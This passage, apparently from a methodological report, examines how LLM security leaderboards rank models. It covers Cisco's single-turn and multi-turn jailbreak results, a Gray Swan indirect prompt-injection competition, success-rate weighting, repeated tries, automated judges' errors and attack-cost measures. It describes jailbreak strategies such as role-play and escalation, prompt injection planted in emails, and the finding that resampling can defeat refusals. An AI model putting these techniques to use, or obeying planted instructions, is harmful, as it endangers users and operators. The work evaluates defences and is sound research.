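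The Nova models may be unusually good at long conversations, but the two sets of attacks also seem to cover different content. Single-turn prompts most often elicited hate speech, profanity and specialised advice, while the multi-turn categories include murder and attempts to extract the system prompt. A model that swears readily but refuses to discuss murder would do badly on the first set and well on the second, however many turns each attack took. Cisco presents its results as comparative, not causal. To isolate the effect of conversation, it would have to test each model with the same requests as both single-turn and multi-turn attacks.

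"Multi-turn" also doesn't describe an attack very precisely. VentureBeat reports that in tests of GPT-5.2 by Promptfoo, which OpenAI has since bought, jailbreaks succeeded 4.3% of the time at baseline and 78.5% in multi-turn scenarios. Cisco's figures for the same model are 4.74% and 23.50%. The baselines are close, but Promptfoo's multi-turn rate is more than three times Cisco's. The two companies probably used attackers of different skill or persistence, or judged the replies differently.

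Cisco divides its multi-turn attacks into five strategies. Role-play succeeded most often, at 29.89% averaged over the models, and gradual escalation least often, at 20.04%. Within each strategy, the gap between the weakest and strongest model was between 79.51 and 89.25 points, and Cisco concludes that the differences between models appear at the level of strategy. This seems overstated, because the gap is already 80.41 points with all the strategies combined, and Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning did badly on all five. The gaps within each strategy could be wide even if the models ranked in the same order every time. Only a ranking for each strategy can show whether the choice of strategy changes that order.

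### How the weights decide the winner

A publisher that tests two attack families and wants one score has to weight them. On Cisco's leaderboard, Sambamoorthy and colleagues weight single-turn and multi-turn results equally. Shvartsman's *Cisco Built an LLM Security Leaderboard* lists Claude Opus 4.5 first with 93.3, the mean of its scores for single-turn (97.8) and multi-turn (88.8) attacks.

Equal weights look neutral, but they express a view that the two kinds of attack matter equally. Alder and Birch show what can depend on that view. Single-turn attacks succeed on 20% of requests against Alder and 40% against Birch, and multi-turn attacks on 70% and 40%. Let *w* be the share of the score that comes from multi-turn attacks:

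- Alder's score is 20(1 − *w*) + 70*w*, or 20 + 50*w*.
- Birch's score is 40 whatever the weight, because its two rates are the same.

The scores are equal when 20 + 50*w* = 40, so *w* = 0.4. Alder wins if multi-turn attacks count for less than 40% of the score, and Birch wins if they count for more. At Cisco's 50%, Birch wins with 40 against Alder's 45. A publisher who believed most attackers give up after one message might choose 25%, and Alder would win with 32.5 against Birch's 40.

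The same calculation works for any two models that each do better on one attack family. If one leads by *a* points on single-turn attacks and trails by *b* points on multi-turn attacks, they tie when multi-turn attacks have a weight of *w* = *a* / (*a* + *b*). Gemini 3 Pro leads Nova Lite by 45.51 points on single-turn attacks and trails it by 44.48 on multi-turn attacks, so they tie at a multi-turn weight of 50.6%. At Cisco's weight of 50%, Gemini 3 Pro leads by half a point, which is well within the margin of error. At 60% Nova Lite would lead by more than eight points, and at 40% Gemini 3 Pro would lead by more than nine.

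Some models' ranks hardly depend on how single-turn and multi-turn attacks are weighted. Claude Opus 4.5 has the lowest single-turn rate of the 15 models and the second-lowest multi-turn rate, so only Nova 2 Lite can rank above it, and only if multi-turn attacks count for more than about 91% of the score. A buyer can be fairly confident that Opus 4.5 did best in Cisco's tests, but much less confident about the order of Gemini 3 Pro and Nova Lite.

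A publisher can also set weights without noticing. If Cisco had pooled all its attempts, multi-turn attacks would have counted for only about 19% of the score, because Cisco ran far fewer of them. Gemini 3 Pro would then have scored roughly 29% and Nova Lite 57%, a difference that comes mostly from how many attacks of each kind Cisco ran.

### A competition in prompt injection

Cisco's study covers attacks by the user. The largest recent comparison of how current-style agents handle attacks by outsiders is a competition run by Gray Swan with the British and American institutes and several developers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes and made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models.

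The competition had 41 scenarios. In some, the agent used tools such as email or a shopping service, in others it wrote code, and in the rest it operated a computer through the screen. Participants wrote the text that an attacker might plant in an email, file or web page. In most scenarios an attack counted only if the agent took a specified harmful action and its final reply hid this from the user. A program checked the action, and a language model scored the reply.

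Participants could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action to aim for. Real attackers seldom have this information, so Dziemian and colleagues call the results an upper bound for attacks limited to a single turn. They also asked vendors to switch off filters that run by default, so the results are for the models alone.

Participants made 8,648 successful attacks and broke every model at least once. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with attacks succeeding 0.5% of the time. Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, from the same family, had rates of 1.0% and 1.3%. OpenAI's models also did well. Moonshot's Kimi K2 had a rate of 4.8%, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came last at 8.5%. Participants broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios, but Opus 4.5 in only 13.

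Four models appear in both this competition and Cisco's study, which makes it possible to compare their order under jailbreaks and prompt injection.

| Model | Multi-turn jailbreaks (Cisco) | Prompt injection (Dziemian and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Nova 2 Lite | 7.89% | Higher than all three Claude models |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11.16% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12.97% | 1.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.53% | 1.3% |

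Nova 2 Lite drops from first of the four to last, while the Claude models keep their order. The rates themselves aren't comparable, because the competition counted every practice attempt as a failure unless the participant submitted it and it passed, but the order is still informative. A buyer who picked Nova 2 Lite for an email agent because of its multi-turn score would have picked the weakest of the four for that job.

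The competition also shows how a ranking can change when adaptive attacks are reused as static ones. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. Opus 4.5 still did best, with 2.5% of the attacks succeeding. But Gemini 2.5 Pro was no longer last. The attacks worked on it 45% of the time, compared with 51% for Amazon's Nova 1 Premier and 53% for Alibaba's Qwen3 VL.

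Test results depend heavily on which model the attacks were collected from. Attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model, but none that had broken Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. A publisher could therefore make a strong model look almost perfect by using attacks collected from a weak one.

Gray Swan and its partners had stakes in the result. Gray Swan sells red-teaming tools and runtime protection, and one of its founders sits on OpenAI's board. Anthropic proposed the competition and commented on its design and on the paper, and its models came first. The site hid the models' names from participants, which made it hard for them to go easy on a favourite. Meta helped develop the scenarios, yet its model did worse than Anthropic's and OpenAI's, so taking part evidently didn't guarantee a good result.

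Hiding names can't remove bias in the choice of attack family, though. Even a fair prompt injection competition would favor a developer that had worked hard on defending against prompt injection. Developers that take part also receive the successful attacks on their own models and can train on them, which may give them an advantage in later rounds. Such ties have continued. Reflection reports in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) that it co-sponsors a Gray Swan contest in which its model Beam is one of the targets.

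Even two tests of prompt injection can rank the same models in opposite orders. OpenAI sells GPT-5.6 in three versions, Sol, Terra and Luna. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's own tests, indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time on Sol, 3.32% on Terra and 2.94% on Luna. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes a different benchmark, on which an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 20.0% of the time against Sol, 30.4% against Terra and 43.9% against Luna. The number of attempts may explain some of the reversal, but the attacks also differed.

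### Tilting a table by choosing families

The simplest way to bias a comparison is to leave out an attack family. A publisher that wanted to favour Google over Amazon could publish only Cisco's single-turn results, in which Gemini 3 Pro scores 18% and Nova Lite 64% (lower is better). To favour Amazon, it could publish only the multi-turn results, in which Nova Lite scores 29% and Gemini 3 Pro 73%.

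Splitting a family is less obvious, because it only adds a heading and readers may even welcome the extra detail. Suppose the publisher of the Alder and Birch table gives every family equal weight. With one single-turn family and one multi-turn family, Birch wins. Now suppose the publisher divides the single-turn attacks into two families, say role-play and encoded text, with the same rates in both. Multi-turn attacks then count for only a third of the score, which is below the 40% at which the two models tie, so Alder wins with about 37 to Birch's 40.

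A developer that tests its rivals' models could also use attacks that its own red team found, after fixing its own model to resist them. These attacks would favour the developer because it had prepared for them, just as vendors have prepared for the internal tests they later publish.

A company that sells protection benefits from choosing attack families that break nearly every model. Multi-turn attacks raised the success rate for at least ten of the 15 models Cisco tested. Cisco uses the results to argue that security has to move outside the model, and says the findings are meant to inform its product AI Defense. Emphasising multi-turn testing is still reasonable, because real attackers can send more than one message. Cisco also reported the large falls in success rate for the Nova models, which a company that only wanted to frighten buyers might have left out.

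A publisher accused of bias can fairly reply that no test can include every kind of attack. The vendor of a low-ranked model can always name an omitted attack that would have improved its ranking. Leaving out an attack doesn't prove bias, because even a publisher with no stake in the results has to leave some out.

Every publisher has to leave out some attack families, and with so many possible omissions, any one of them is weak evidence of bias. But some reasons for an omission are better than others. A useful test is whether the stated reason would still apply if the results had favoured a different model. "We couldn't afford human attackers" passes this test. "Multi-turn attacks aren't realistic" is suspicious from a developer whose model does badly on them, particularly if it tested them before leaving them out.

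### What makes a choice defensible

A publisher should start by saying which attacker it has in mind, because otherwise nobody can judge whether the attack families fit. Dziemian and colleagues do this well. They specify what the attacker controls, sees and knows, and admit that they give the attacker more information than is realistic. Cisco says that real adversaries iterate, which is surely true of some, but it doesn't say how many stop after one message or how much harm each kind does. Its equal weights therefore have little justification except simplicity.

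Publishing results by family matters even more, because it lets buyers correct a choice they disagree with. Cisco's leaderboard shows single-turn and multi-turn results separately, so a buyer who thinks multi-turn attacks should count for 70% can recalculate the score. Nova 2 Lite would then beat GPT-5.4, since the two tie when multi-turn attacks count for about 65%. But buyers can't reweight a family that the publisher never tested. Cisco's tables don't show, for example, how well a model resists instructions hidden in an email.

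A publisher should also explain why it left out any attack families. Cisco dropped a sixth multi-turn strategy because it had too few attacks per model for a stable comparison, which is a good reason no matter which model the omission helps. It would be worse to leave out a family because every model resisted it, since buyers would want to know that.

Sometimes a family doesn't apply to every model. Three models in the Gray Swan competition couldn't process images, so participants attacked them in only 29 of the 37 scenarios, leaving out those in which the agent operates a computer. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst in those scenarios, where 16.2% of attacks succeeded. Dziemian and colleagues report that Gemini would still have come last without them, but by a much smaller margin. A reader comparing it with DeepSeek V3.1, which wasn't tested on those scenarios, should use only the results for the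 families on which both models were tested.

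## Deciding what counts as a successful attack

After running its attacks, a publisher has thousands of replies to turn into a score. It must decide how many tries an attacker gets at each harmful request and which replies count as a success. Either choice can change which model ranks first.

### When two success rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues treat an attack success rate as an estimate of the probability that an attack succeeds under a particular threat model. Their definition of a threat model covers the attacker's knowledge and resources, what kind of reply counts as success, and which requests attackers are likely to make. A publisher can't test every request an attacker might make or get a perfect verdict on every reply, so it tests a list of requests and uses an imperfect judge to assess the replies.

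On this view, a comparison of two rates is sound if the probabilities behind them are comparable and each rate measures its probability accurately. If a medical trial compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one, the probabilities wouldn't be comparable, and adding patients wouldn't help. If the trial used three years for both drugs but lost half the death records for one, the survival rate for that drug would be inaccurate.

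Chouldechova and colleagues work for Microsoft, which might gain if people trusted published success rates less, but much of their argument is arithmetic that anyone can check.

Attack success rates from different studies are comparable only if the studies define success the same way. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of automated judges, used a scale from 1 (outright refusal) to 5 (full compliance) and treated everything from 3 (partial compliance with significant caveats) upwards as harmful. Instructions that wouldn't work still counted if the reply showed an intent to comply. That definition is reasonable for a company worried about how its chatbot behaves in public, while a government worried about weapons would reasonably care more about whether the instructions work.

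The problem also affects comparisons between categories of harm. A table may show that a model complies more often with requests for adult content than with requests for hate speech, but the adult-content requests may have been milder. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to setting a beginner's exam in one subject and a graduate exam in another.

### The number of tries

Suppose one try at a request succeeds with probability *p*. It fails with probability 1 − *p*, and if the tries are independent, *k* tries all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore:

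1 − (1 − p)^k

If *p*, the chance that an attack succeeds on a single try, is 0.01 and the attacker gets 392 tries, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99^392, or about 0.98.

The figure of 392 comes from a real comparison of two attack methods on Llama 2 13B Chat. Huang and colleagues' new method draws many replies from the model under different sampling settings. They took eight replies from each of 49 settings, or 392 per request, and a scoring program picked the most promising one for the judge. The rival method was gradient-based, meaning that it uses the model's internal calculations to search for text that weakens its refusals. It ran for 500 steps but got only one reply per request at the end. The reported success rates were 89% for the new method and 31% for the rival.

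Chouldechova and colleagues object that these rates measure different things: one measures how often at least one of 392 replies succeeds, and the other how often a single reply does. A fairer test would have let the rival use 392 of its 500 intermediate attempts. The rival might still have lost, but the published figures can't show that.

They also tested repetition alone by sending the 160 requests from Chu and colleagues' study to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, at a high temperature and with no jailbreak. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. In Chu and colleagues' study, the best of the 17 jailbreaks had reached 88% on Llama 2, and most of the others were below 60%. The two studies used different judges, and many of the requests were harmless, so the 83% is weak evidence of how dangerous Llama 2 was. The models are also old. But repeating a request can raise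 the chance of at least one success on any model whose replies vary, so anyone who claims that an elaborate attack works should show that it succeeds more often than sending the same request 50 times.

The number of tries can also reverse a ranking. Suppose Alder always complies with two of ten harmful requests and never with the other eight, while Birch has a 10% chance of complying with any of the ten each time it is asked. If testers make each request once, Alder complies with two and Birch with an average of one. If they make each request ten times and count a single compliance as a success, Alder still complies with two, but Birch complies with an average of six or seven.

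| Tries per request | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 10% |
| 3 | 20% | 27% |
| 10 | 20% | 65% |
| 50 | 20% | 99% |

Birch is more secure than Alder against an attacker who gives up after one or two tries, but less secure against a more persistent one. The one-try average doesn't show this because it leaves out how the risk is spread across requests. How risk is spread also explains why repeated tries helped attackers more at high temperatures in Chouldechova and colleagues' tests of Llama 2. At those temperatures, more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one.

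A publisher that favours one model could therefore choose the number of tries that makes that model look best. A company that sells protection has a simpler incentive to allow more tries, because they can only raise the success rate against every model. The right number depends on the attacker. A service that suspends accounts after a few refusals is close to the top row of the table, while an attacker who runs a script overnight on a stolen account is closer to the bottom. If publishers reported the success rate at several numbers of tries, buyers could pick the row that fits them.

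The formula assumes that each try is independent. An adaptive attacker learns from failures and may do better than the formula predicts. Resending the same jailbreak will gain an attacker little if the model is set to give nearly the same reply each time.

Chouldechova and colleagues found that published studies use the term "Top-1" for two different success rates. One lets the attacker use a different jailbreak for each request, and the other requires the same jailbreak for all of them. If one jailbreak works on the first five of ten requests and another works on the other five, the first rate is 100% and the second is 50%. The first is more relevant to an attacker who wants one particular answer, and the second to an attacker who wants a reusable tool.

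### How a judge's errors change the score

A judge can miss a successful attack or count a failed one as a success. Let α be the true success rate. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of successful attacks that it counts as successes, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. Successful attacks then add TPR × α to the published score on average, and failed ones add FPR × (1 − α):

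Expected ASR = TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this to construct an example in which the same judge gives different scores to two equally secure models. Attacks succeed half the time on both models, and the judge classifies 80% of each model's replies correctly. The error rates in the table follow from their figures.

| | True success rate | TPR | FPR | Judge's accuracy | Expected ASR |
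|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.16 | 80% | 0.46 |
| Model B | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 80% | 0.60 |

Out of 100 replies from Model B, the judge correctly counts 45 of the 50 successful attacks and wrongly counts 15 failures as successes, for a total of 60. For Model A, which also had 50 successes, it correctly counts 38 and wrongly counts eight failures, for a total of 46. A publisher could truthfully say that its judge is 80% accurate on every model and still report a 14-point gap between two models with the same true success rate.

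Real judges treat models differently. Andriushchenko and colleagues, whose results Chouldechova and colleagues cite, found that two judges often misclassified a safe style of reply from Claude 2.1 as harmful but seldom did so with other models. In the same work, the attack success rate was 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet under a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% under a judge based on ChatGPT, reversing the models' order.

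False positives matter most for the models that best resist attacks. If attacks truly succeed 1% of the time, a judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 2% will report a success rate of about 2.9%, and more than two-thirds of those reported successes will be false. Differences at the top of a leaderboard may mostly reflect how often the judge mistakes each model's refusals for successful attacks.

False positives also build up with repeated tries. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe replies, independently each time, a model that never complies will appear to have complied with 98% of requests after 392 tries at each. Real errors are less independent, because a judge tends to make the same mistake on similar replies. But *A Coin Flip for Safety* found the effect in practice with an attack that drew up to 10,000 replies per request, using small random changes to the wording. In one comparison,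 this attack had the highest success rate of those tested, but the lowest once the researchers allowed for false positives. They suggest collecting several flagged replies for each request instead of stopping at the first.

### How reliable current judges are

*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports the most pessimistic recent measurement of automated judges' accuracy. The researchers ran five kinds of attack on four open-weight models and compared four judges with 6,642 human labels. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, where guessing would be right half the time, the judges' average accuracy was either 53% or 57% (the paper gives both figures). On replies to plain requests, one judge was right 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for a larger Gemma model.

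The title exaggerates what this means for a leaderboard. People labelled only replies that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful. This left out most of the plain refusals, which are easy to judge and make up the bulk of replies in most tests. The result therefore shows that judges are poor at telling real successes from false alarms among doubtful replies. That is still a serious weakness, because the scores of models that usually refuse depend on those replies.

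*Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) reports much better agreement with people, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86 for its judge, Claude, on whether a reply was unsafe. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Claude is probably a better judge than the specialised models in the other study, and the replies it judged may also have included more easy cases. A simple program that looked for telltale phrases labelled fewer than 1% of the replies unsafe and missed most of the unsafe ones.

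A judge's reliability also depends on the subject. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, found that language models recognised overt harm, such as violence, more reliably than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. Different judges often disagreed about the same reply, and the language and style of the text affected their verdicts. A judge that works well on weapons requests may therefore be a poor choice for assessing replies about fraud.

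Style can strongly affect which of two sources a judge rates as safer. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested 11 judges and found that apologetic wording alone could shift their preferences by up to 98%. Larger judges weren't consistently harder to mislead. If Alder apologises before answering a harmful request and Birch doesn't, Alder may look safer even though both give the same help. Both researchers work at Cohere, but the finding doesn't obviously favour its models.

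### Judges made by ranked developers

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own output or that of related models. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, calls it a conflict of interest when a model or a close relative judges safety-filtered versions of that model. Strictly speaking, the developer has the conflict, because the model gains nothing from the result.

A judge's bias toward its own replies is hard to measure because those replies may deserve their high ratings. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) tries to separate bias from quality by using three other models as reference judges. It found that the style of the replies and the data used in the later stages of a judge's training can both influence the bias. The reference judges are an imperfect standard because they came from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, which often appear in rankings themselves.

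In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed style altogether by having ten models judge sets of story constraints that the judges themselves or other models had picked from a shared list. Self-preference disappeared when the judges didn't know who had made a selection. When selections were labelled, the judges gave higher scores to those labelled as their own and lower scores to those labelled as another model's, even if the labels were false. A leaderboard should therefore hide model names from its judge, but that may not be enough, because replies to harmful requests do have a recognisable style.

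*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest measurement to security scoring. Models rated coding and tool-use actions as less risky when the action appeared as the model's own earlier turn in the conversation. Merely telling a model that it had produced the action didn't have this effect. Leaderboards usually show the judge a reply as fresh text, so this leniency should affect them less than it affects a system that monitors itself.

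This evidence doesn't establish how large self-preference is in jailbreak tests, or even which model it would help. A judge biased toward its own family's style might rate a borderline reply from that family as safe. But if the judge has to decide whether a reply would be useful to an attacker, the same bias could lead it to rate the reply as more detailed and helpful, which would count against the developer.

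A judge made by a ranked developer would make a comparison less independent even if the judge had no measurable self-preference. The developer decides what the judge is trained to treat as harmful, and that choice probably reflects its own usage policy more than its rivals'. It may also have used the same judge, or a similar one, to train the model under test, in which case the model would have learned to write replies that the judge passes. If the judge is a closed model, the developer can also change or withdraw it between editions of a leaderboard.

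The simplest remedy is to use a judge from a developer that isn't in the comparison. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* could use Claude because it tested no models from Anthropic. A leaderboard that ranks every major developer can't do this, but it can average scores from different developers' judges, as HELM Safety did with OpenAI's and Meta's. With two judges, averaging halves the effect of a bias that only one of them has. The leaderboard could also use an open-weight judge, which the publisher can keep unchanged and outsiders can examine.

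### Correcting for the judge

A publisher can measure its judge's errors by having people label a sample of replies. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the error rates separately for each model and, where relevant, each attack method. An overall accuracy figure isn't enough, as Models A and B show.

With the error rates in hand, the publisher can work backwards from the judge's score to the true rate:

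α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This gives (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 = 0.50 for Model A and (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 0.50 for Model B, so the false gap disappears. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend this correction in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. It goes back to a 1978 method for imperfect medical tests, and they add a margin of error that includes the uncertainty in the human-labelled sample. They found that a judge's raw verdicts could rank models differently from human votes on Chatbot Arena, and that the correction helped to recover the human ranking.

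*A Coin Flip for Safety* uses a simpler correction, which multiplies the success rate by the share of flagged replies that are actually harmful. This removes false alarms but doesn't restore the successes that the judge missed. It would give Model A 38% and Model B 45%. Both rates would be too low, and the false gap between them would shrink but not disappear.

The full correction needs many human labels. If people label 100 successful and 100 failed attacks on Model B, the corrected rate has a margin of error of about 9 points either way by Lee and colleagues' formula, even if the judge scores an unlimited number of other replies. Narrowing it to 3 points would take roughly 1,800 labels for that model alone. If the publisher ignored the judge and had people score 200 replies chosen at random, the margin would be about 7 points. With a judge this weak, the publisher would be better off using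 the human scores directly. Lee and colleagues found the same with all seven judges they tried on Chatbot Arena data, though a judge did well enough on an easier test to be worth using.

The correction also assumes that the judge's error rates are the same in the labelled sample as in the full test. A publisher that labelled only Alder's replies to single-turn attacks couldn't safely use those rates for Birch, or for multi-turn attacks on Alder. Another assumption is that the human labels are correct, which is doubtful for borderline replies.

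Using several judges is cheaper but less effective. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that panels of judges agreed better with people and were harder to mislead with apologies, though even the best panel remained sensitive to wording. Judges can also make the same mistakes. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the judges agreed almost unanimously about replies to some requests but were consistently wrong. *Can LLMs Rank the Harmfulness of Smaller LLMs?* (2025) similarly found that large models' harmfulness ratings agreed with one another but not with those of students or experts.

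Using several judges therefore gives reasonable protection against one developer's bias, but little against errors that all the judges make. A publisher can use disagreements between judges to help decide which replies people should read first. But people also need to read a random sample, or they will miss the replies that every judge got wrong.

### Measuring what an attack costs

A success rate doesn't show how hard the attacker had to work. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) imagine two models that are asked for a defamatory article. One complies at once, and the other refuses nine times and complies on the tenth try. Both have a success rate of 100% at ten tries, although the second took ten times as much work. Security engineers have long judged locks and codes by the effort needed to break them, and measuring an attacker's effort applies that idea to models.

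The simplest version, in *TRACE* (2026), divides the attacker's average effort per request by the success rate. If attackers make an average of six tries per request and succeed on half the requests, each success takes 12 tries on average. The result doesn't depend on how many requests the test contains, but it is undefined when no attack succeeds, and it depends on when the attacker gives up.

Ehghaghi and colleagues instead count the arithmetic operations in an attack and plot the success rate against that total to find how much computation a 50% success rate takes. They tested ten small open-weight models with gradient-based attacks, attacks that put the request into ready-made templates, and attacks in which another model repeatedly rewrites the request. The table shows the computation for two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, in trillions of operations.

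| Attack and model | Success rate after ten tries | Cost to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based, 0.5 billion parameters | 99% | 20.0 |
| Gradient-based, 7 billion parameters | 73% | 399.7 |
| Template, 0.5 billion parameters | 99% | 8.2 |
| Template, 7 billion parameters | 94% | 22.8 |

The larger model was 20 times as expensive to break with the gradient-based attack, but less than three times as expensive with templates. A sensible attacker would use templates, so the template figure, 22.8, is more relevant. When a publisher measures several attacks, the cost of the cheapest one that works is a better measure of a model's security than the average.

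Measuring cost can also show that a ranking depends on the attacker's budget. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Qwen3 4B with a version that had extra safety training. Under the attack that keeps rewriting the request, the ordinary version was harder to break at small budgets and the safety-trained version was harder to break at larger ones. A single success rate would have shown only one of these rankings. In other cases, measuring cost added less. For example, the safety-trained version was easier to break with the gradient-based attack, but the success rates already showed that, at 67% for the safety-trained version and 36% for the ordinary one.

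Here too, averages hide differences between kinds of harm. Under the template attack, the safety-trained version cost about five times as much to break in some categories as in others. Harassment was among the most expensive categories and cybercrime among the cheapest, so the overall figure would offer little reassurance to a buyer worried about hackers.

The measure needs a threshold, and a model can look much stronger than it is if an attack's success rate is just below that threshold. For example, the rewriting attack succeeded on 42% of requests against one version of a model called Tulu 3, so the results give an infinite cost for reaching 50%. The measure also relies on an automated judge, with the problems that such judges have, and the attacks didn't adapt to the models' defences.

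The count of operations includes running the target model, so attacking a bigger model takes more operations partly because running it does. An attacker who uses a closed model through a paid account pays the developer's price, regardless of how much computation the model uses. The reported totals also look doubtful. By the paper's own formula and average text lengths, running the judge once should take about 32 trillion operations, which is more than the total reported for breaking several of the models. The comparisons between attacks are probably more reliable than the totals, though an error in counting the judge's operations would affect them too.

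Other measures count the resources that limit attackers in practice. Davies used working hours, and Timm and colleagues estimate the dollar cost for an attacker who tries candidate jailbreaks one at a time. Hours reflect skill and patience better than computation does, but they depend on who did the work, and dollar costs change with prices. A publisher also has to decide what kind of attacker to assume. A company selling protection could make every model look easy to break by assuming an expert with a stock of ready-made attacks, and a developer could make its own model look hard to break by assuming a beginner.

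These figures mostly describe the first person to break a model. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) simulates attackers whose chance of success grows with the time they spend. Once somebody releases a universal jailbreak, the other attackers in the simulation can carry on as if the safeguards weren't there. The effort needed to find a jailbreak then protects the public only until somebody shares it. After that, protection depends on how quickly the developer can block it.

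## Turning scores into a ranking

After the judging, a publisher usually ranks the models by score. A ranking is easy to remember and quote, but it doesn't show how far apart the models are. Birch would rank first and Alder second whether attacks succeeded on 40% of requests to Birch and 45% to Alder, or on 5% and 90%. The ranking also doesn't show how easily it would reverse if the publisher ran the test again, or that Alder did better than Birch against single-turn attacks. Readers can recover some of this information if the publisher prints enough detail next to the rank.

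### Averages that hide a gap

HELM Safety's main score is the plain average of five tests. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of AI, recorded six models' scores from version 1.16.0 of HELM Safety. The table shows two of these models. The best possible score is 1.

| Test | What it checks | GPT-5 | Grok-4 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Refusal of undisguised harmful requests | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
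| SimpleSafetyTests | Safe replies to blunt requests about severe harms | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| BBQ | Social bias | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.03 |
| Anthropic Red Team | Resistance to attacks from an old red-teaming exercise | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| XSTest | Refusing unsafe prompts but not harmless ones that sound similar | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| **Average** | | **0.98** | **0.84** | **0.14** |

Grok-4 looks somewhat less safe than GPT-5 on the average score, but it complied with roughly 60% of harmful requests on HarmBench, compared with about 2% for GPT-5. The average shrinks the gap because the other four tests are easy. Across all six models, HarmBench scores range from 0.40 to 0.98, while no other test has a range wider than 0.08. HarmBench therefore accounts for about four-fifths of the difference between the two models' averages, even though it has only a fifth of the weight. If Stanford had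 added five more tests that both models passed equally well, the difference between their averages would have halved to about 0.07.

Averaging did not distort the order much in this case. GPT-5 comes first and Grok-4 last by either measure. But a buyer who sees that Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.91 would probably not guess that it scored 0.65 on HarmBench.

The Future of Life Institute (2025) also recorded a large gap outside HarmBench, on HELM's AIR benchmark, a separate set of safety tests on which GPT-5 scored 0.93 and Grok-4 0.40. But the average hides differences between the leading models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was just behind GPT-5 overall, at 0.90, but it was ahead on content safety (0.88 to 0.83) and well behind on system and operational risks (0.81 to 0.98).

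Kaiyom and colleagues designed HELM Safety to cover six kinds of risk, including discrimination and harassment, so a broad average suits their purpose better than a security buyer's. They also publish the score for each test, which lets readers see the problem. These scores come from a superseded edition and are now useful mostly as an illustration. Stanford AIMS marks HarmBench as saturated, which generally means the best models score too close to the top for the test to separate them. According to systems-analysis.ru's *HELM Benchmark*, Stanford put HELM into maintenance mode on 1 June 2026 and plans no new evaluations.

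### Gaps of a point or two

As of late November 2026, F5's leaderboard gives four figures for each model. The first is CASI, its security index. F5's *Introducing the CASI Leaderboard* (2025) says that CASI accounts for the severity and sophistication of each successful attack and the least effort needed to break the model, but it doesn't give the formula. The second is the model's average performance on popular capability benchmarks. The third is called the "risk-to-performance ratio" (RTP), but the published figures match a weighted average of 60% CASI and 40% performance, not a ratio. The fourth is the cost of running the model relative to its CASI. F5 Labs lists this last figure as 0.00 for GPT-6 Luna, presumably because a price is missing.

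Sorting the top ten by RTP instead of CASI moves Claude Sonnet 5 from first to ninth and Claude Opus 5.5 from eighth to first. Performance varies much more than CASI among these models, so RTP mostly ranks them by capability.

Sorted by CASI, the models in third to ninth place are within 1.53 points of one another, and F5 prints no margins of error. CASI isn't a success rate, so outsiders can't calculate an exact margin. They can get a rough idea by treating it as the percentage of attacks that a model resisted. If two models resist shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of *n* independent attacks each, the 95% margin on the difference between them is:

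1.96 × √[(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / *n*]

The models in third and ninth place scored 93.31 and 91.78. F5 would need to run about 2,300 attacks on each model for the margin of error to be as small as that gap. It would need about 72,000 per model to separate third from fifth, and about 480,000 to separate third from fourth, which are a tenth of a point apart. It would need roughly double these numbers to have an 80% chance of detecting real gaps of these sizes. F5 says it adds over 10,000 new attack prompts to its library each month. If it ran 10,000 on every model, the margin would be about 0.7 points, enough to separate third from ninth but not third from fifth.

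Sending every model the same prompts reduces the margin of error, because only the prompts on which two models get different verdicts affect the comparison. If two models differed on only 200 of 10,000 prompts, the margin on the gap between their scores would fall to about 0.3 points, which is still three times the gap between the third and fourth models.

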